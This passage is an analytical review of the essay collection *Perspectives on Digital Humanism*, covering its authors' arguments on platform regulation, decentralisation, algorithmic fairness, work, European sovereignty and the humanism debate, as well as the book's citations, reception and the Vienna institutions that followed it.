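The EU's Digital Markets Act, still a proposal when the book came out, largely meets his concern. It imposes duties in advance, but only on very large "gatekeepers". Parker had co-written an expert report proposing a "grey list" of practices that a platform could defend by arguing that they did consumers more good than harm. The final law does not allow that defence. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, much as Larus wanted. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

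American courts have given Stanger's position less support. She had said the states' competition lawsuit against Facebook was worth watching. A judge dismissed it in 2021, and in November 2025 he also rejected a parallel federal case, finding that Facebook's owner, Meta, had no monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube.

### Rebuilding the web

Lee doubts that rules for companies achieve much, and George Zarkadakis, a technologist at the Atlantic Council, is even more sceptical. He compares regulating today's web to regulating an ornithopter, a machine with flapping wings, in the hope that it will reach the stratosphere. In his view, regulation only moves power over citizens from companies to governments.

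Zarkadakis wants a web in which every person and device has a digital identity that others can verify, and people own the data linked to theirs. A website that needs to know someone's age could read that and nothing else. People could sell access to their medical records, or pool their data with others and bargain together. They would keep their data on personal machines and exchange it directly, using a blockchain. This is a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single one can rewrite it. Zarkadakis hopes that income from data could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

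Zarkadakis gives no figures for this. Facebook's revenue in 2021 was about $41 per user, before costs. A basic income of $1,000 a month would come to $12,000 a year, almost 300 times as much. Many other companies profit from the same person's data, and he expects its value to rise as AI replaces workers, but the gap is still very large. He also writes that verifiable identities would make surveillance impossible. They could just as well make it easier, unless something stopped companies and governments from linking everything a person does to one identity.

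In the next essay, Hans Akkermans, Jaap Gordijn and Anna Bon argue that decentralised technology does not necessarily bring decentralised control, which undermines Zarkadakis's plan. The big platforms already run on decentralised networks, and decision-making about some blockchains is highly centralised. They want everyone affected to have a say and decision-makers to answer for the results. They cite as evidence the field studies of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, which found many communities that successfully manage shared resources through rules they make together.

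Events since 2021 support them. Zarkadakis had high hopes for NFTs, blockchain certificates that artists could use to sell digital works, but trade in them collapsed in 2022. Bluesky, a social network designed to let users move their accounts to another provider, doesn't need a blockchain. It had more than 40 million registered users by the end of 2025, but nearly all of them had stayed on the company's own servers.

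### People left out of the design

Bon and seven co-authors, who work in the Netherlands, Ghana, Argentina and Malaysia, use the term "digital coloniality" for historical inequalities that persist in digital systems. Data centres, profits and decisions are concentrated in rich countries. Other countries have to accept the standards set there, because the more people use a standard, the harder it is to do without it. They therefore do not expect Internet access alone to bring equality. About three billion people had no access when the paper was written, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated 2.2 billion in 2025.

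Their alternative is to design technology together with the people who will use it. In Mali, a farmers' organisation asked for a platform for trading seed. The developers' first version, a website, overlooked local needs. After talking more closely with the farmers, they produced a telephone service in the local language, Bambara, which people who cannot read can also use. In northern Ghana, five small communities tried Tibaŋsim, a system for which villagers collect and enter farming information themselves. Zarkadakis's web of personal cloud computers would be of little use in these communities, where Tibaŋsim uses ordinary voice calls and local radio.

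The Malian case is good evidence that outside developers miss requirements that are obvious to users. It is weaker evidence of how much good the finished systems do, because the authors give no figures on use or income. Such projects also would not change who owns the world's data centres.

### Who appears first and who gets paid

A search engine has to rank some results above others. Canca, of the AI Ethics Lab, cites figures showing that 28.5% of Google users click the first result and fewer than 1% click anything on the second page. Her example is an image search for "professor". In May 2021, about 20 to 22% of the pictures showed women, while women held 42% of tenured and tenure-track posts in the United States. The share should be 42% if the results ought to be accurate, at least for Americans, and 50% if they ought to promote equality. If the results ought to follow users' clicks, the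 share could fall below the 2021 figure, because people may click on what fits the stereotype.

Canca concludes that lists of good principles cannot settle such questions and that the public has to debate the trade-offs. Her example involves less conflict than she suggests, since the search results would have needed to show more women to be either accurate or equal. A company could have begun improving its results without first choosing between 42% and 50%. The choice gets harder when race, age and disability also count.

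Robin Burke, of the University of Colorado, considers fairness to people other than the user of recommendation software. Suppose a recruiter clicks slightly more often on male candidates. The software then recommends more men, the recruiter clicks on more of them, and the bias grows. By the usual standard the software is doing well, because its recommendations match the recruiter's clicks. Burke would have designers consider the candidates too, for example by requiring a minimum of diversity in every list. This is harder with candidates than with songs, because any number of people can enjoy the same song, but a good candidate is worth less to each recruiter if many others get the same recommendation. Users may therefore have to accept some disadvantage for the sake of fairness, and companies would have to stop telling them that the service exists only for their benefit.

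Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a version that does not rely on profiling. Both rules help users but do little for candidates whom the platform never recommends.

Fairer rankings would not be enough in music streaming. Peter Knees, of TU Wien, puts the average payment at about $0.004 per play, so a million plays bring in about $4,000. Most of that goes to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, which passes on a small fraction to the artist.

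One reform would change how music streaming services divide subscribers' money. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10, and one plays a star's songs 90 times while the other plays a local band's songs 10 times. If the service pools the money and divides it by number of plays, it pays $18 for the star's songs and $2 for the band's. If it divides each subscriber's money separately, it pays $10 for each. Deezer has promoted the second method, but Knees objects that the money would still go to producers and publishers, not directly to artists. Streaming eliminated most record shops, but the record companies kept their power because every service needs their old catalogues.

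Knees observes that film streaming seems to have been better for the people who make films, and that the American film industry is strongly unionised. This suggests that unions may have helped, but he does not test whether they did. He also wrote that the music platforms did not yet seem profitable, but Spotify has since reported its first full-year profit, for 2024. That year it also stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months.

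### Work without jobs

Daniel Samaan, an economist at the International Labour Organization, distinguishes work from jobs. Work is anything people do to meet their own and each other's needs. A job is a bundle of tasks that someone performs for pay, and industrial societies have tied income, education and status to having one. In *Job Scenarios 2030*, slides for a lecture to the initiative, Samaan (2022) says that jobs can run out but there will always be more work to do.

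Samaan thinks digital technology is breaking up jobs in two ways. Data help producers and customers find each other, which reduces the need for managers and middlemen to pass on information. Machines also take over individual tasks. Samaan cites Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who scored about 2,000 work activities in the United States for how well they suit machine learning, combined the scores for each occupation, and found many occupations suitable. Samaan warns against reading this as a forecast of job losses, because employers designed today's tasks around today's technology.

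Samaan would welcome the end of the job system. He claims that almost everybody hates it and that it keeps many people busy with useless tasks. By one estimate, the share of American jobs in "transaction industries", which process and convey information, rose from about 15% in 1900 to 40% in 1970. He guesses that the share is now over two-thirds and regards most of this work as unproductive. That is hard to accept, since the category includes accountants and insurance agents, and a factory that stops paying its suppliers will soon stop producing. Middlemen have not disappeared either, since Uber and Amazon are themselves middlemen and far more powerful than the ones they replaced.

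In the lecture, Samaan listed what would have to change. People would receive some form of basic income alongside the existing system. They would have access to digital infrastructure for making more of what they need themselves, and education would prepare them for this without awarding degrees. Taxes and regulations would discourage large corporate structures. He did not say how high the basic income should be or who would pay for it.

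Samaan expected work to be transformed more than jobs to be replaced, and did not predict sudden mass unemployment. Unemployment figures do not measure how the tasks within a job change. He also believes that societies invent jobs because they need them, which would keep unemployment low even if much of the work were pointless. Asking workers gives better evidence of whether their work is pointless. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell, 2021) found that only about 5% of workers in the EU felt their work was not useful.

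Samaan wants people to depend less on having a job, but European law has moved in the opposite direction by extending job protections to more people. A 2024 directive on platform work makes it easier for drivers and couriers to count as employees if a platform directs and controls them. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Europe's choices

Paul Timmers, of the University of Oxford, starts from the lawyer Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", meaning that software sets rules for behaviour much as laws do. Governments now want to set rules for software. Timmers argues that a state's sovereignty depends on its people accepting its authority and on other states recognising it, and that technology affects both. If citizens prove who they are with a Facebook account, a company has taken over a basic function of the state. In the Netherlands, discriminatory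 software for detecting misuse of child support, combined with strict bureaucracy, caused serious injustice to thousands of people and brought down the government.

Timmers wants lawmakers and engineers to design laws and technology together. He also proposes that a law could fund technology to replace some of that law's provisions, with less human oversight once the technology has passed a proper assessment. This is hard to reconcile with the Vienna Manifesto, which reserves decisions affecting human rights for humans, and his own Dutch example is a good reason for caution. A 2024 EU law addresses his concern about identity by requiring every member state to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People will be able to use it to prove their age without revealing anything else, as Zarkadakis wanted, but governments will back the system.

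George Metakides, of the Digital Enlightenment Forum, believes that Europe can achieve digital sovereignty in the 2020s through regulation, investment and a single digital market of 450 million people. He defines sovereignty as a balance in which anyone who tries to harm Europe also risks harming themselves, which does not require self-sufficiency. He points out that more than 120 countries have followed the EU's example on data protection law. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replies in effect that Europe is a superpower only in regulation and has little technology of its own, apart from two makers of telecommunications equipment. He asks whether Europe should concentrate less on regulating American companies and more on working with the United States, since China is building a more authoritarian rival to the American Internet.

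Both options look less promising now. Metakides mentions a plan to double Europe's share of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the Commission expected the share to rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. Martin's option requires a willing partner. He wrote just after Donald Trump, who in his words "cared little for the USA's alliances in Europe", left office, but Trump returned in January 2025.

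### Telling the diagnoses apart

The same phones and platforms now operate under different laws, which makes it possible to test the case for better governance. If weak government is the main problem, commissions should fall further in the EU, and users should switch more often, than in similar countries without such a law. If little changes even where regulators enforce the rules, network effects or technical design are more likely causes. Decentralised services could test Zarkadakis's view by showing, over several years, whether their users spread across many providers or gather on one, as Bluesky's users have so far.

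To decide between Stanger and Zuboff, researchers could compare services funded by advertising with similar services in the same country funded by subscriptions or donations. If they all collect about as much data, profit from surveillance is not the main reason for collecting it. Bon and her co-authors' approach could be tested in a field trial in which some villages, chosen at random, help design their system and others receive a finished one. The important results would be those measured a few years after outside funding ends. Testing Samaan's idea would require long trials of a basic income that record how people spend their time as well as whether they keep their jobs. His evidence would be stronger if many participants took up unpaid care, teaching or environmental work.

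## How the book has been received and used

The people closest to the Vienna initiative trace its origin to the manifesto rather than to *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, which came out two and a half years later. The book was the initiative's first, and many of the manifesto's authors wrote for it. Its editors call the manifesto "the basis of our joint undertaking", and the Digital Humanism Initiative, on its page for the book, describes it as "the latest contribution" to discussions already under way. The WWTF gives its own 2019 study and the manifesto as the starting point in Vienna. TU Wien also starts from the manifesto and lists the book as one of a dozen milestones.

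So the book did not found the initiative. Whether it became a reference work depends on who uses it and for what.

### Endorsements and reviews

The book's page carries eight endorsements. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, calls the book a "tasty eclectic buffet of ideas", and William Aspray, of the Charles Babbage Institute, calls it an "impressive collection". These endorsements are publicity, and four of the endorsers write mostly about digital humanism or education in general. None mentions a particular essay or argument. One endorser, Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, later wrote a chapter for the initiative's textbook, Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues' *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024).

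No journal seems to have published an independent review of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. The Living Library, a website about governance and technology, reprinted the book's own description without assessing it. Wael Badawy (2025) did review the textbook, recommending it in *Computing Reviews* as "an essential resource".

The closest thing to a review of the 2022 book is *Do we really need a "Digital Humanism"?* (2024), a critical article by Federica Buongiorno and Xenia Chiaramonte, of the universities of Florence and Catania. They concentrate on the preface, the manifesto and the essays by Lee, Nardelli and Nowotny. They challenge the outlook of these texts and do not try to judge the collection as a whole.

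### What the citation counts show

Citation counts from Crossref, where publishers register the references in their publications, are a rough measure of academic use. In spring 2026, Crossref listed 65 citations for Russell's essay, 7 for Nida-Rümelin's, 5 for Nowotny's, 4 for Lee's and 1 for Samaan's.

The citation counts are incomplete because they depend on publishers supplying their reference lists and on software matching each reference to the right work. A citation of the whole volume may not be counted for any individual essay. Critical citations are counted the same as favorable ones, and Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, for example, cite Lee to disagree with him. The counts also don't measure use in teaching or government.

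Some of the 65 citations of Russell's essay may really be references to his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, because the essay's title, "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control", is also the book's subtitle. Russell also wrote a closely similar essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. It makes the same case against fixed objectives at greater length, and adds a short history of AI and an estimate of its possible economic value. Researchers who cite either essay are probably interested in how to control AI, and may never have heard of digital humanism.

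### The textbook of 2024

The textbook grew out of a summer school that TU Wien held in 2022. Three of the collection's four editors also edited the textbook, and the fourth, Lee, contributed a chapter. The four new editors included Nida-Rümelin and Stanger, who had both written essays for the collection.

| | *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* | *Introduction to Digital Humanism* |
|---|---|---|
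| Editors | Werthner, Prem, Lee, Ghezzi | Werthner, Ghezzi, Prem, Jeff Kramer, Nida-Rümelin, Bashar Nuseibeh, Stanger |
| Origin | Invitations to colleagues | Lectures at a summer school |
| Contents | 46 essays of about 7 pages | 39 chapters of about 16 pages |
| Format | Left to the authors | Common structure, with student questions and reading lists |
| Downloads by March 2026 | 824,000 | 1 million |

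More than 20 of the 60 essayists also wrote for the textbook, according to the chapter list in CommBox's *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024). Vardi wrote again about resilience, Timmers about sovereignty and Samaan about work, while Stanger moved from surveillance to cryptocurrencies. Russell, by far the most cited of the five, did not contribute, nor did Weidenfeld, Canca or Zarkadakis. The textbook has more on software engineering and security than the collection, and less on the arts. It includes a chapter by Claude Draude on gender and digital technology.

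The essayists had left the meaning of "digital humanism" open, and the textbook defines it more clearly but does not settle on a single definition. In the textbook, Nida-Rümelin and Klaus Staudacher define it as an ethics for the digital age that follows the core ideas of humanist philosophy and practice. They take humanism to combine an idea of what makes us human with a way of living up to it. In the preface, however, Werthner and colleagues call for a digital humanism that describes, analyses and above all influences how technology and humankind affect each other, which is closer to a programme of research and political action than to a branch of ethics. A sociologist who measures the effects of platforms would fit this second definition but might not fit the first.

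The preface also takes sides where the essays did not. Its authors "lean towards rejecting technological determinism" and do not expect market forces to repair the damage digital technology does. Lee's doubts about control opened the first part of the 2022 collection and are still in the textbook, but now as one of 39 chapters.

The textbook has stronger download figures than the essay collection. TU Wien Informatics' *1 Million Milestone for Digital Humanism* (2024) reported more than a million downloads for the two books together. By March 2026 the textbook alone had reached a million, according to *History, impact, and future of the Digital Humanism movement* (2026), an event notice from bidt, a Bavarian research institute that helped to fund it. These totals are very large for academic books, but they don't measure the number of readers. TU Wien Informatics used "accessed" and "downloaded"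 for the same total, and a student who opens five chapters may be counted five times. A Springer representative cited in TU Wien Informatics' *1 Million Downloads for "Introduction to Digital Humanism"* (2026) compared the textbook's downloads to those of major reference works.

### Which text later authors rely on

A few examples from 2024 to 2026 suggest that authors use the three texts for different purposes, but there are too few to show how common each use is. *Exit (digital) humanity* (2024), by Antonio Lucci and Andrea Osti of the University of Turin, examines three landmark texts: Milad Doueihi's *Pour un humanisme numérique* (2011) for the French debate, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's book for the German one, and the Vienna Manifesto for the English one. It quotes the manifesto from its reprint in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, so a citation index could record a use of the book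 by a paper that discusses none of its essays.

Metakides, who had written for both books, also began with the manifesto in a July 2026 lecture for newcomers, *Digital Humanism an introduction* (Metakides, 2026). *Digital humanism prioritises collective good and sustainability in digital design*, an article in the journal of Laurea, a Finnish university, uses Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher's definition of digital humanism from the textbook. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, by contrast, engage with particular essays.

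The best support for calling the book a reference work comes from EURIDICE, a teaching project that the European Union started. EURIDICE's *Digital Humanism books surpassed 1M downloads* (2024) describes the subjects of both the collection and the textbook as "foundational" for its courses, so the description supports the two books equally. This is evidence of real use, but not an independent assessment, because at least nine of the project's partner institutions had supplied authors for the books.

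### Who is "the human"?

Critics of humanism have long objected that its ideal human was a white, educated European man, and that Europeans used this ideal to justify ruling others. The editors raise this charge in the introduction that the Digital Humanism Initiative published online. They deny it and cite their position on digital sovereignty as evidence. This is a weak reply, because Europeans can want independence from American companies without caring about anyone outside Europe. The essay by Bon and her co-authors on digital coloniality would have been better evidence.

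The editors also accept that anyone who puts humans at the centre has to say who these humans are and which of their traits are essential. They say only that digital humanists are discussing these questions.

Lucci and Osti don't think that is enough. They argue that every humanist starts from some picture of a normal human being, and that anyone who doesn't fit it then looks like a deviation. They object to the manifesto's statement that digital technologies are "questioning our understanding of what it means to be human", which in their view presumes that everybody shares such an understanding. The statement could equally be read as an admission that the understanding is no longer secure. Their other observation is harder to answer. The manifesto invites academics, industrial leaders, politicians and professional bodies to help make policy. It calls elsewhere for broad public debate, but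 it doesn't offer citizens the same part in policymaking.

To get around the problem, Prem suggests in *Principles of digital humanism* (Prem, 2024) that digital humanists should worry less about the essence of humanity and more about *humanitas*, the Latin word for kindness. Engineers would then ask whom a system might hurt and how to take care of them, which they can do without a list of essential human traits. Prem also wants feminists and people from other cultures to help set the aims of a design.

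This avoids one dispute, but people who agree that care matters may still disagree about what it requires. Prem and Zarkadakis, for example, both believe they are protecting the individual. Prem regards privacy as part of human dignity and doubts that anyone can sign it away for money, while Zarkadakis wants people to be free to sell access to their medical records.

The initiative has begun to work outside Europe. It held its first African summer school in 2025, and TU Wien DIGHUM's *Program overview* lists another in Accra, Ghana, in August 2026. Evidence that participants from outside Europe had changed the initiative's aims would better answer the charge of Eurocentrism.

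### Humanism and capitalism

Christian Fuchs, a media scholar at Paderborn University, wants to keep humanism and make it more radical. According to the publisher's description, his *Digital Humanism* (2022) attributes growing inequality to decades of neoliberalism and places robots and AI within "digital capitalism". Fuchs also wants to decolonise universities, so he evidently thinks humanists can correct the Eurocentrism of their tradition without abandoning the tradition. If he is right about the economy, the manifesto's attack on monopolies is too narrow, since ten competing platforms could exploit users and workers as much as one.

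Buongiorno and Chiaramonte also criticise the manifesto's economics. The manifesto calls on governments to "restore market competitiveness". They argue that breaking up a monopoly to revive competition is still neoliberal, even if it sounds like a challenge to big business. On the account they follow, neoliberals never wanted the state simply to withdraw, but used it to create and enforce markets. They add that AI and digital networks use so much energy that people need to rethink how capitalism organises the whole sector.

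They count Lee's essay as further evidence. They argue that if users share responsibility for bad technology and privacy rules may backfire, then his advice amounts to educating the public and leaving the engineers alone. This overstates his position, because Lee also allows for regulation and penalties. They also attribute to Lee a phrase about machines as "powerful assistants" that they earlier quoted, in slightly longer form, from Nardelli.

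The textbook's editors reject "the logic of the free and unregulated market". This doesn't answer Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, who also object to regulated markets. But their definition is so broad that it covers almost any competition law, and they don't say which policy would fall outside it. The sociologist Philipp Staab, whose work Prem discusses, is more specific. He describes the largest internet companies as owners of markets rather than monopolists within them. The owner of an app store decides who may sell there, what sellers pay and what information they get. A regulator who accepts this view would worry less about consumer prices and more about who writes the store's rules.

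Prem finds that digital humanists are often liberal or social democratic, sometimes conservative and occasionally mildly Marxist, and he regards the initiative as above party lines. This helps it bring people together, but also makes them unlikely to agree on anything as divisive as Fuchs's programme.

### Are people and technology separate?

Another group of critics calls itself posthumanist, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. Some posthumanists expect superior machines to replace people, an idea Prem rejects as alien to digital humanism. Critical posthumanists instead object to placing humans above everything else and to drawing a sharp line between people and their tools. In *A conceptual analysis and an argument* (2024), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who describes himself as a "critical friend" of digital humanism, asks for a version that is more political and posthumanist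 in this second sense.

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte explain the objection with an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour argues that a person holding a gun is a new combination that may pursue a goal neither the person nor the gun had before, so explaining a shooting requires studying the two together. He rejects both the claim that guns kill, as if the weapon turned its owner into a murderer, and the claim that people kill, as if the gun made no difference.

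Buongiorno and Chiaramonte object to the editors' talk of coevolution because it assumes that people and technology were separate before they began to influence each other. They prefer the organisation scholar Wanda Orlikowski's view that the two were never separate. People become what they are through clothes, food and tools, which people in turn produce. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte would therefore aim to live alongside machines rather than control them. They do not want to treat people and machines as equals in every respect, since someone has to answer for the damage. But they think that ignoring the machine's part can lead to injustice, and they draw on the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who would give digital systems a limited legal status.

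Much of this is compatible with digital humanism. One can accept that a gun changes its owner and still put the owner on trial. Cases are harder when many connected systems cause a loss that no single person could have foreseen. Even then, a law could require the companies that profit from the systems to compensate the victim without proof of fault, whether or not software has any legal status.

### An editor's own criticism

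Prem sums up digital humanism in five principles: digital technology changes people and evolves with them, it must protect people and the environment, it should strengthen democracy and society, people can shape it, and machines are not people. He sees no conflict between the fourth principle and Lee's essay, because people farm and breed animals even though nature also evolves without our full control.

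Prem admits that digital humanism's answer to the problems it describes is "not yet fully convincing". He says it offers few technological alternatives and developers cannot use it as a guideline. Companies have started to adopt the term, but mostly for convenient interfaces and inclusive design, and they are less keen on limits to their own power. Prem is a little hard on his own book when he says there are few technological alternatives, since Russell's assistance games and the contact tracing design that Hötzendorfer describes are both examples.

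Prem also finds an "inherent paradox" in the idea. Computing rests on the belief that numbers and rules can model practically everything, including living beings, which seems to put humans and machines on the same level. Yet digital humanists reserve a special place for humans. This is less of a paradox than it looks, because something that can be modeled with numbers and rules, such as a storm, is not necessarily a computer.

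In January 2024 he wrote that digital humanism was not yet a discipline, because it lacked its own method, body of knowledge, curricula and institutes. Institutions in Vienna have since supplied some of these. Three universities, the WWTF and the city set up a doctoral college that year, and the initiative held its first research conference in November 2025. TU Wien announced the conference proceedings as an open-access volume.

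### The conference and the center in 2026

The Association of Digital Humanism scheduled a larger conference for 24 to 26 June 2026 at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. PhilEvents' *Digital Humanism Conference 2026* (2026) explains the conference's motto, "Orientation in turbulent times", by citing warnings of existential risk from technology, speculation in AI, trade conflicts and open war. The sessions listed in OCG's *Digital Humanism Conference 2026* (2026) cover several of the book's subjects, such as platform power, labour and digital sovereignty, and newer ones such as young people's use of social media.

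During the conference, TU Wien, the University of Vienna, the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU) and Central European University (CEU) announced that they were founding the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna. According to WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026), the universities planned to establish a limited company on 1 July and start work in the autumn. Researchers will stay at their own universities while the center coordinates projects, conferences and fellowships. The designated director is Peter Knees, who wrote the book's essay on music streaming and has held a UNESCO chair in digital humanism since 2023. According to a CEU press release, a ten-year financial plan is already in place.

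In these announcements, no one credits the book for the conference or the center. WU Vienna does not mention it, and TU Wien lists it in a chronology but not as a factor in the center's founding. Knees and his co-chair at UNESCO, Neidhardt, both contributed to the book, but they already worked at TU Wien, where the initiative began, so their later positions are not evidence of the book's influence.
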